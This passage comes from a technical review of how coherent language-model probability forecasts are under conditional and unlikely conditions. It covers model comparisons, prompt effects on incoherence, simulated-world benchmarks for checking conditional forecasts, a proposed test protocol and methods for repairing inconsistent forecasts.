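| Residuals on the first check | 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Residuals on the second check | −0.6, 0.3, 0.0 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.2 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Average squared mean | 0.010 | 0.125 |
| σ²/3 | 0.070 | 0.003 |
| Persistent residual | 0 | 0.35 |

The two forecasters' residuals are nearly the same size on average. After the correction, the first forecaster's result is negative, which Potash counts as zero, while the second's is only slightly smaller than before.

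These are the results for the real models, in log-odds:

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
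| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The mean residual is the average absolute residual on 90 items, in the first wording only. The persistent residual covers the reworded checks and gives extra weight to large values, so it is higher than the mean residual for DeepSeek, which is almost exactly right on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

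The best two models are quite coherent. On average, direct and implied answers differ by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual and similar rewording noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers could remove much of GLM's inconsistency, but most of Gemini's would remain. But the two intervals overlap a good deal, so this is only moderate evidence that the models differ.

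Arithmetic caused few of the failures. When the prompt stated every probability, all seven models had mean residuals of 0.055 or less on the two simpler kinds of item. The largest residuals came from items that described the evidence only in words, such as "almost always correct", and asked about a claim made up of several linked parts. Gemini averaged 0.64 on them and Haiku 0.80. Questions about 15% unemployment are more like these items, because the forecaster isn't given the probabilities.

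The persistent errors mostly varied from item to item and had no common direction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's were 0.11 lower.

Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that this is partly mechanical. If the direct answer and the implied answer are both close to the truth, they must be close to each other, so a large residual means that at least one of them is well off, though it doesn't show which. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, and the implied answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

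Longer reasoning didn't seem to make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek, which wrote by far the most, came third. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same check within each model. This comparison showed no clear link between reasoning length and coherence, and the 95% interval for the correlation included zero for all seven models.

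One set of items asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians imposed a certain charging speed. On one of these items, DeepSeek and GLM both made the mistake described in the earlier interest rate example. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share among batteries that had been charged slowly, although its own other answers implied 0.605. The models otherwise handled the distinction between intervening and observing almost perfectly.

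### When direct and rebuilt estimates disagree

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested whether models' estimates about groups of people follow the total probability rule. They divided a population in two and kept dividing the parts. Then they asked models for an estimate about each subgroup and averaged the answers, weighted by each subgroup's share of the population. When asked about the whole population directly, leading models often gave an answer that differed from this average.

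In a closer study, the prompts described particular kinds of people, and the combined estimates were often nearer to real human data than the direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy". The models seem to have useful information about subgroups that their overall estimates don't fully reflect.

Potash didn't find the same advantage. The answer rebuilt from a model's other probabilities was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The tasks are very different, so both findings can be right, but together they give no general reason to prefer either method. Both studies also relied on the total probability rule, so neither could detect a bad answer about an unlikely subgroup or cause.

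### Prompt effects in stock forecasts

The most detailed evidence on prompts comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who collected 365,100 answers about stock returns. They used 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of one event. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model received each in a separate session.

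Andrews and Sarkar then used a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit. Call the events 1 to n, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the face value of the tickets that the bettor buys on it, with negative numbers for tickets sold. The program chooses the bᵢ to make the guaranteed profit g as large as possible, subject to two requirements:

- In every possible outcome, the sum of bᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) over the events that happen, minus the sum of bᵢ × pᵢ over those that don't, is at least g.
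- The sizes of all the bᵢ, ignoring sign, add up to at most $1.

One set of answers shows how this works. The model gave these probabilities for the next day's return:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's trade | Cash at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a ticket that pays $1/3 | −$0.1333 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a ticket that pays $1/3 | −$0.1278 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a ticket that pays $1/3 | +$0.2722 |

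The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys tickets on the first two events and sells one on the third, for an initial gain of $0.0111. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased tickets pays what the bettor owes on the third. If it falls outside that range, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the $0.0111 either way, and according to the program, no other set of trades on the 14 events guarantees more.

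Guaranteed profit varied far more across the 15 models than Brier scores did, and the differences in coherence were also easier to detect. The 95% interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for 101 of the 105 possible pairs when comparing profit, but for only 32 pairs when comparing Brier scores.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so its remaining incoherence of 0.002 per dollar was mostly not random. Rounding answers to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005.

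Nevertheless, the incoherence changed a great deal when Andrews and Sarkar changed the prompt. They tried these variations on GPT-OSS-120B only:

| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself, then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
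| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask together about two events, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average the answers from up to five runs | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Higher for most notes, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", both of which significantly raised incoherence. The largest increases came from a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a note expressing optimism. Optimism might be a weak sign that the stock will rise, but a model that treated it as evidence should have adjusted all 14 probabilities together.

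The effect of the headline matters most for real forecasters, because most of the strong ones search for news. A headline gives the model more information, but the model has to weigh it anew in each session. If the weight varies between questions, the answers will be inconsistent. A forecaster that runs a new search for every question may also find different articles each time, which would add another source of inconsistency.

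These results also show that repeated runs alone can't establish whether a model's forecasts are stable. GPT-OSS-120B almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but adding a remark about coffee made its answers less consistent.

Adding questions that linked several days raised the guaranteed profit, and so did joint questions about pairs of stocks. Including a second stock's returns in the prompt also raised incoherence, even when all the scored questions were about one stock.

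Asking all the questions at once nearly eliminated incoherence for GPT-OSS-120B, much as a shared chat reduced it in Filbry and colleagues' experiments. It didn't help Jev, whose average mismatch between a label and its opposite was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the questions separately or in one request. Separate sessions are better for testing, even when a shared one would reduce incoherence. Jhang points out in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) that asking for related probabilities together makes the rule visible to the model. The test then measures only whether the model can apply a rule it has just been shown.

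### Why these results don't cover unlikely conditions

Potash deliberately excluded unlikely events. The correct probabilities of the outcomes and possible causes all lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because a model's estimates satisfy the law of total probability almost automatically when these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The test therefore included no conditions with a probability of 5% or less.

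The scoring also hides small probabilities, because Potash treats anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. This made little difference for most models, but Gemini gave more answers of exactly 0 or 1 than the others, and its mean residual rises from 0.26 to 0.37 if the limits are 0.1% and 99.9%. The 1% limit would be a serious problem for extreme conditions. In the unemployment example, it would change the joint probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 to 0.01, and the ninefold mismatch would disappear.

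Andrews and Sarkar's ranges aren't rare either. If returns followed a bell curve, each outer range would have a probability of about 16%. Some joint events are much less likely. For example, two unrelated stocks would both fall by more than one standard deviation on about 2.5% of days. But the models only had to estimate the chance of that event, not suppose that it had happened.

In one additional experiment, they did include a condition, asking GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead if the stock was still listed. Guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the usual figure. But the condition is likely to hold for most stocks, and the longer horizon could explain the increase just as well.

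Joy's study came closer, although it concerned classification, not forecasting. Each model assigned a text to a broad category, then to a specific label, and then to a specific label again on the assumption that each broad category in turn was correct. Most of those assumptions were improbable for any given text. In one case, Jev gave the label "pay bill" a probability of 1 for a request for help with an electricity bill, but gave banking, the category that contains that label, a probability of 0. Another category was named "utility", which probably caused the confusion.

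Joy's scores weight each answer by the probability of its assumption, so answers under improbable assumptions barely affect the scores. Rescoring the recorded answers with the category assumed would be an easy first way to examine extreme conditional queries.

### A protocol for unlikely conditions

A researcher can extend Potash's method to test whether unlikely conditions make a forecaster less coherent. The following proposal combines the lessons above, and nobody seems to have tried it.

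1. Pair each unlikely condition X with an ordinary condition W for the same outcome Y, as in the question set for 15% unemployment.
2. For each condition, ask three questions in separate sessions: the probability of Y given the condition, of the condition with Y, and of the condition without Y.
3. Ask each question in three wordings that mean the same thing, and run each wording three times. Keep the news articles and the room for reasoning the same throughout.
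4. Calculate the gap between the direct and implied conditionals for each wording, then subtract rewording noise separately for X and for W.
5. Report the difference between X and W with an interval.

The gap in the fourth step is easiest to calculate from the two joint answers:

gap = ln[F(Y given X) / (1 − F(Y given X))] − ln[F(X and Y) / F(X and not Y)].

With this version of the log-odds gap, two positive joint answers can never imply a conditional above 1. It doesn't use the stated F(X), so the researcher should check separately that the two joint answers add up to F(X). An answer of 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, so the researcher should ask again in a finer format and report how often this happens.

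Runs need to be averaged on the logarithmic scale, because ordinary averages can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Suppose a forecaster sometimes expects a bad year and sometimes a good one, and is perfectly coherent each time:

| | F(X) | F(Y given X) | F(X and Y) | F(X and not Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-year sessions | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 0.0020 |
| Good-year sessions | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
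| Ordinary average | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.00925 | 0.00325 |

The averages imply a conditional probability of 0.00925/0.0125 = 0.74, but the average direct answer is 0.5. Averaging the logarithms avoids this mismatch. The log-odds of the direct answers average to zero, as do the logarithms of the ratios between the joint answers, so the gap is zero. Andrews and Sarkar point out that averaging answers can never raise their measure, but their result doesn't extend to conditional probabilities.

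Running the question several times is better than asking for five estimates in one answer, because estimates from a single answer depend on each other, as Jhang notes. In Jhang's experiments, asking models to attach weights to their estimates also raised their average error on problems with a known Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points.

Noise must be subtracted separately for each kind of condition because answers about unlikely conditions are probably noisier. Suppose a forecaster has no persistent incoherence, but its gaps vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.9 for unlikely conditions and 0.3 for ordinary ones. Averaging three wordings leaves an expected squared gap of 0.81/3 = 0.27 for the unlikely conditions. Subtracting the noise for unlikely conditions correctly gives zero. Subtracting the noise averaged over both kinds of condition, 0.45/3 = 0.15, would leave 0.12,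 a spurious persistent gap of about 0.35, which is as large as Claude Haiku 5.5's in Potash's test.

Comparing the three wordings can only reveal noise from the parts of the prompt that change. Potash introduced every supposition as something learned from "a completely reliable check". If that phrase distorts a model's answers, the distortion would count as persistent incoherence. The ordinary condition helps with this problem because the same phrase would appear in both halves of the pair. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some prompts would also be useful, given how much such sentences affected GPT-OSS-120B.

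The final comparison should be made within pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of which questions to ask. Averaging more runs reduces only the first. Comparing results question by question reduces the second, since hard questions tend to be hard for both sides. In one of Wang's examples, a test of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison can detect a difference between two models only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Pairing and averaging lower that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

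For each pair of conditions, the researcher therefore subtracts the corrected squared gap under W from the corrected squared gap under X. The researcher should keep negative values, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards. Suppose the differences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. With 25 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the result could easily be chance. With 100 pairs, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If several conditions describe the same recession, the researcher should resample them as a group, as Andrews and Sarkar did with stocks on the same date.

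Testing a hundred pairs would take 5,400 prompts, since each pair has two conditions and each condition has three questions, each asked in three wordings and run three times per wording. At the prices Potash paid per prompt, that would cost about $13 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $60 with Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters that search the news and combine many model calls would cost more.

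## Checking conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

When a coherence test finds a conflict between direct and implied conditionals, a researcher needs to know how often Y follows X to tell which is closer to the truth. In a simulated world, the researcher can run a saved state forward thousands of times, until even a rare X has happened enough times to estimate how often Y follows.

Lee and colleagues checked conditional forecasts in simulated worlds on a large scale in the November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim. They tested questions about rare events and conditional questions, but none of their conditions had a probability below 10%. Their method would work for rarer conditions with more replays.

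### How ForecastBench-Sim works

The benchmark uses three simulators. Micropolis is the open-source release of SimCity, the 1989 city-building game. FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-run civilizations compete. Starsim models how a disease spreads from person to person.

A program runs each world to a chosen point, saves its complete state and writes a report on it. A FreeCiv report has about 300 lines on each civilization's cities, treasury, army and diplomatic relations, plus a log of past events. The forecaster sees only the report and the questions. The researchers then replay the saved state 1,000 times with different random seeds. If a tornado strikes in 30 of the replays, the true probability of a tornado is about 3%.

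This makes it possible to remove luck from the score. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster gives it f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part is the same for every forecaster, so Lee and colleagues subtract it and report only (f − q)², the *excess* Brier score. For rare events they use a logarithmic version, measured in bits:

excess bits = q × log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

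Measuring in bits detects errors in small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. By the Brier score, giving 0.001 instead of 0.009 in the unemployment example was a much smaller error than giving 55% instead of 60%. In bits, it was the larger error, at 0.017 compared with 0.007.

### Rare events

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* notes that forecasts can be calibrated overall but not in the tail, so rare events need a separate test.

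The 2025 paper adds that the reverse can also happen.

In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues paused 15 cities after 20 and 30 game years and asked 24 models questions such as whether a nuclear meltdown would occur within three years. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 were tail questions, with a true probability above zero and at most 5%. The true probabilities of these events averaged 1.5%, but every model overestimated them, with mean forecasts between 5% and 30%.

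No model beat a constant forecast of 0.05, but that is a hard standard because it relies on knowing that none of these events has a probability above 0.05. A fairer comparison is the base rate, the average true probability of the same question in the other cities, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. More capable models also overestimated the probabilities less. The rank correlation between a model's mean forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, was −0.68.

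In the strategy game, mean forecasts for tail questions ranged from 0.13 to 0.34, while the true average was 0.02. Only nine models beat the base rate.

The size of the error depends partly on how many questions are in the prompt. In the main test, each prompt for the city simulator had 50 questions. Lee and colleagues also gave eight models the questions for five cities in prompts of different lengths. The models overestimated rare events by an average of 7 percentage points with 50 questions per prompt, 10 points with four, and 15 points with one.

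Some of the difference between prompt lengths came from GPT-5 Mini copying the sample answer in the instructions, 0.65. It gave exactly that number in about a quarter of the one-question prompts. Leaving out all answers of 0.65 reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Longer prompts don't always help, though. In the strategy game, forecasts for likely events were also lower with longer prompts, which made those forecasts worse.

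Coherence tests are likely to produce the larger errors because they ask each question in a separate session. A researcher should at least avoid sample answers that a forecaster could copy. The way a forecaster overestimates small probabilities also affects the conditional probability implied by the product rule. If it multiplies them all by the same factor, the implied conditional doesn't change. But suppose the right answers are 0.01 for X and 0.001 for X and Y together, and the forecaster adds 0.05 to both. The implied probability of Y given X rises from 0.1 to 0.051/0.06 = 0.85. Asking about X without Y would expose this error, because the forecaster would again add 0.05 and answer 0.059 instead of 0.009. Its two joint answers would then add up to 0.11, nearly twice its answer for X.

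### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this is a bad way to judge forecasters, because always predicting disaster is a good strategy if only disasters count. The paper mentions the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public, and they were acquitted only in 2015.

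In one simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster predicts the predictable part exactly, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

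Scoring probabilities only when the event happens can also make the worse forecaster look better. Suppose a slump has a 1% chance each year. An honest forecaster always says 1% and an alarmist always says 90%. Over 1,000 years with ten slumps, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.0099 and the alarmist's is 0.80, where lower is better. If only the ten slump years are scored, the honest forecaster gets 0.98 and the alarmist gets 0.01. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this rewards dishonest exaggeration, since nobody checks the alarmist's forecasts in the other years.

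A test of extreme conditional queries also keeps only the cases in which something rare happened, but it doesn't have this problem because the forecast is about Y given X, and the researcher keeps every replay with X, whether or not Y followed. A forecaster that exaggerates the probability of Y loses points whenever Y fails to happen. The problem would return if the researcher used only these replays to judge F(X), or chose pairs of X and Y because Y had happened. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by the forecast avoids the bias, so the researcher can safely choose conditions by the forecaster's own F(X).

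Lee and colleagues chose their rare events by true probability, before drawing any outcomes, to avoid rewarding exaggeration. But this can make a good forecaster appear to overestimate. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but an event has a 1% chance in one and a 39% chance in the other because of details the reports leave out. The best possible forecast is 20% for both. A set of questions about rare events would include only the first city, where 20% is twenty times the true probability.

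This probably explains much of the result from the strategy game. The base rate averaged 0.17 on the tail questions, slightly below the models' average answer of 0.21. The models could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones, and on events with a true probability of at least 95%, none scored better than it would have by always answering 0.5. The evidence of a real mistake is stronger in the city simulator, where the same models gave different answers to the same questions when only the prompt's length changed.

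### Updating on a revealed fact

For the conditional questions, Lee and colleagues paused eight FreeCiv games at turn 60. A model first estimated the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire between two civilizations by turn 120. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again in the same conversation. The correct answer to the second question was the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only replays where the fact held. These questions are observational, so the product rule applies.

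In 185 of the 400 combinations of a question and a fact, the fact changed the true probability by more than 0.05. In those cases, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They evidently interpret conditional questions as intended, which models in the institute's earlier test reportedly did not.

But the models were bad at judging how far to move their forecasts. Forecasts moved by about 0.18 on average, while the true probabilities moved by only 0.07. Averaged across models, the moves rose about one for one with the true shifts, but with a lot of scatter, so the models weren't consistently overreacting. Asking twice didn't cause the large moves either. When the researchers repeated 100 of the questions without revealing anything, forecasts moved by only 0.027 on average, compared with 0.187 when they revealed a fact.

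As a result, updating hardly changed accuracy. The average gain in excess Brier score was −0.002, so the forecasts became very slightly worse. Most of the harm came from 56 combinations in which the fact and the question were about the same quantity, such as a loss of cities followed by a question about the number of cities. In these combinations, updating worsened the forecasts of 23 of the 24 models, and the average loss across all 24 was 0.053. In the other 344 combinations, the average gain was 0.006.

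The gain is an imperfect measure of updating, because it also depends on the first forecast. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 before the fact and 0.5 after it. A model that starts at 0.6 and correctly moves up by 0.2 ends at 0.8. Its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09, although the update was exactly right. For a first forecast f, a true starting probability p, a true shift Δ and a move d, the gain is

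2d(p − f) + 2dΔ − d².

The first term is the effect of the original error. A coherence test checks the relation between answers, so comparing d directly with Δ is better.

The models' original forecasts had large errors. After the models were given the fact, their excess Brier score averaged 0.119. A forecaster that knew the true unconditional probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. Even the base rate from other games scored 0.064, better than every model. The models were therefore mostly wrong about how likely the event was in the first place, so this test measures their conditional reasoning less than its name suggests.

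This test provides even less evidence about extreme conditions. Lee and colleagues used a fact only if it held in at least 100 of the 1,000 replays, so no condition was rarer than 10%. Rarer conditions can change a probability much more. If Y has a 30% chance and X a 50% chance, Y given X can be at most 60%. If X has a 1% chance, Y given X can be anything from 0 to 100%, so a forecaster that is bad at judging how much to update can make larger errors.

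### Vaccination in a simulated epidemic

The Starsim questions are interventional. Each world has 5,000 people, and its report covers the first 20 days of an epidemic. The models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or 60, with or without a vaccination campaign on day 21. In the mildest of the four epidemics, the median number of new infections by day 60 was 2,824 without vaccination, 1,383 if a quarter of the population was vaccinated, 494 if half was, and 55 if 90% was.

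The models took the vaccination campaign into account. Of the 23 models with complete answers, 22 were more accurate than they would have been if they had reused their own forecasts for the epidemic without vaccines. More capable models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.67).

They still did worse than they could have with the information they had. The report gives everything needed for the standard equations of an epidemic, in which S people are susceptible, I are infectious and N is the whole population:

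- change in S per day = −βSI/N
- change in I per day = βSI/N − I/10

Here β is the number of contacts per day (about six) times the chance of infection per contact, and 10 is the average length of an infection in days. Without vaccination, solving these equations gives forecasts that differ from the true medians by 2% to 12%, and only 7 of the 24 models scored better. A forecaster that can write and run code could use the equations directly.

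These questions don't test the product rule, because the researchers impose the campaign and it has no probability of its own. An earlier experiment suggests that conditional wording alone doesn't make forecasts less accurate. In the June 2026 version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a conditional question whose condition changed nothing, and the model's Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question.

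### Comparison with real measles outbreaks

Lee and colleagues also looked for the same mistakes in simulated and real data. When asked for a range of possible numbers in FreeCiv, the models set the top of the range too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time.

The error was larger with American measles records from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, reported cases exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile 82% of the time, averaged over 28 models. Most prompts contained only the numbers, but the error was no smaller in a subset that identified them as measles cases.

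The measles result is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected outbreaks by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues warn against. They chose sufficiently large outbreaks and used the full season's data to start each forecast before the peak. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions would look too low on outbreaks chosen because they grew. The FreeCiv result doesn't have this flaw, although it too came from an exploratory search, after an earlier hypothesis about the lower end of the range failed.

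In FreeCiv, models gave too much probability to rare yes-or-no events and too little to high numbers. These results came from different questions, so they don't prove that the models were incoherent, but incoherence would be easy to test for. A forecaster whose 75th percentile for a city's population is 50,000 should give a 25% chance that the population exceeds 50,000 when asked in a separate session. The same check works for conditional forecasts if both questions assume the same condition.

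### How far the results carry over

The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate what they can do. Lee and colleagues raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 FreeCiv questions. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 0.5 to every question. Lee and colleagues didn't try the highest settings, and the models had no search or programming tools.

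The reports also leave out parts of the saved state. The true probabilities depend on all of it, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't always reach an excess score of zero. The epidemic equations show that the missing information doesn't explain all of the error.

Finally, the worlds are much simpler than the real one, and their rules are probably in the models' training data. Rankings on the benchmark still agree well with those on two real-world forecasting leaderboards, Metaculus's FutureEval (a rank correlation of 0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), but less well with those on ForecastBench (0.37). The models' general ability may explain most of this agreement. After adjusting for it, the intervals for all three correlations include zero.

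### The missing experiment

In June, Lee and colleagues suggested that future work test whether conditional forecasts obey the axioms of probability. The November paper measures only accuracy. A researcher could test both by asking the full set of coherence questions about a simulated city and replaying the simulation to find the true answers.

The main difficulty is the number of replays needed. If X has a probability of 1%, it happens in only about 10 of 1,000 replays, and only those 10 are usable. With n usable replays, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true conditional probability. When p is 0.5, where the error is largest, 10 usable replays give a standard error of 0.16, which is too large to be of much use. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 0.25/0.02² = 625 usable replays, or about 62,500 in total.

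That is affordable in Micropolis, where a ten-year replay takes about 110 milliseconds on one processor core:

| Probability of X | Usable replays per 1,000 | Replays for a standard error of 0.02 | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 6,250 | 11 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | 12,500 | 23 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 62,500 | 1.9 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 | 625,000 | 19 hours |

The same replays can be used for every condition and outcome in that city. FreeCiv is much slower. Lee and colleagues needed about three hours on 27 cloud machines for 8,000 replays. At that rate, 62,500 replays of a single game would take almost a day.

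The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run 1,000 replays of a saved city to find events that seem to have a probability of about 1% to 5%.
2. Keep the events that the forecaster itself rates at 5% or less, with a fresh F(X) for the test as before.
3. Ask the other coherence questions about each X and about an ordinary condition W in the same city.
4. Run 62,500 new replays and calculate the true answers from these alone.

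The new replays are necessary because the first 1,000 make some events look more common than they are by chance. An event with a true probability of 0.5% will appear ten or more times in 1,000 replays about 3% of the time, and a search through many events will pick up some of these. The second step may remove many conditions for weaker models, since these models often assign rare events probabilities well above 5%.

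Suppose X is a nuclear meltdown within three years and Y is the city losing more than half its population within ten. A forecaster gives the same answers as in the unemployment example: 0.01 for X, 0.9 for Y given X, and 0.001 for both. In 62,500 replays, X happens 600 times and Y follows in 510 of them. The true values are 0.0096 for X, 0.85 for Y given X, and 0.0082 for both. The forecaster's direct answer for Y given X is nearly right, but its answer for both is about eight times too low. If Y followed in only 60 of the 600, the answer for both would be right and the direct answer for Y given X would be badly wrong. The coherence test gives the same result in both cases.

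Micropolis could also help to test whether forecasters distinguish observing a disaster from causing one. Some of its disasters strike at a fixed rate, while others happen only when a variable such as pollution passes a threshold. A disaster that strikes at a fixed rate isn't evidence about the state of the city, so observing it and causing it should lead to the same forecast. Observing a disaster that depends on a threshold is evidence that the variable passed it, but causing the disaster is not, so the two forecasts can differ.

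The researcher could use 100 saved states to get 100 pairs of conditions that don't all depend on the same few cities. This would take about 190 hours on one core or 12 hours on 16. Lee and colleagues used only 30 saved states, but running the same cities with other seeds would produce more. The 5,400 prompts in the protocol for unlikely conditions would cost about $35 per model at the average price Lee and colleagues paid for one-question prompts.

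### Known conditional quantities in real data

Large surveys offer another way to get true answers without waiting for events. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 questions built from American health records, company funding data and job advertisements. Of these, 159 have one to three conditions chosen at random. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The answer can be calculated from the data, but such a combination is unlikely to appear in anything the model has read.

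The models gave a probability distribution for each answer. On average, most models were no more accurate than an estimate based on five randomly chosen people, companies or jobs in the group. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-case estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the funding questions and 37% of the job questions. These models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

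OpenEstimate doesn't specifically test rare conditions. It drops any group with too few records, and most of its answers are averages, not probabilities. But a researcher could use the same data to ask what share of adults have X, what share have both X and Y, and what share of those with X have Y. Since all three answers are known, the researcher could use the product rule to check whether a model's estimates conflict, and the data to find which are wrong. If 1% of people have X, estimating the share of them who have Y with a standard error of 0.02 would again require about 62,500 records.

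Questions based on survey data are about groups of people at one point in time. A model could answer them well and still misjudge a future with 15% unemployment, where it has to work out how events would unfold. Simulated worlds are closer to forecasting in this respect, but unlike survey data, they aren't real.

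## Repairing inconsistent forecasts

A failed coherence test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Repairing the forecasts means choosing which answers to change, and changing the wrong ones makes the probabilities consistent with the original mistake. Nobody seems to have tested a repair on forecasts about unlikely conditions, so the repaired figures for the unemployment example are calculations, not experimental results.

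### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

The simplest repair is *projection*, which replaces the answers with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. The closest set is usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

Projection works well for an event and its opposite. If a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, projection changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The total squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that projection lowers the total Brier score whatever happens, provided the coherent answers form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two coherent sets of answers is also coherent.

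Projection can still make individual answers worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first answer was right and projection makes it wrong, although the second answer improves by more in squared error.

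The unemployment example is harder because very different sets of answers satisfy the product rule:

| Repair | F(X) | F(Y given X) | F(X and Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |
| Change only the conditional | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Change only the joint probability | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Change only F(X) | 0.0011 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |
| Least squares | 0.0060 | 0.90 | 0.0054 |
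| Least squares in log-odds | 0.0034 | 0.89 | 0.0030 |
| Bettor's most profitable prices | 0.0040 | 0.75 | 0.0030 |

Least squares changes almost only the small probabilities. Moving the joint probability from 0.001 to 0.009 adds 0.000064 to the sum of squares, while moving the conditional from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.64, or 10,000 times as much. The repair therefore multiplies the joint probability by more than five and lowers the conditional by less than 0.0001. A finance ministry asking how shares would do in a slump would get almost the same answer as before.

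Switching to log-odds makes changes to small probabilities count for more, but the conditional probability still falls only to 0.89. Lowering it to 0.1 would change its odds by a factor of 81, whereas the other two answers need to change by a combined factor of only about nine.

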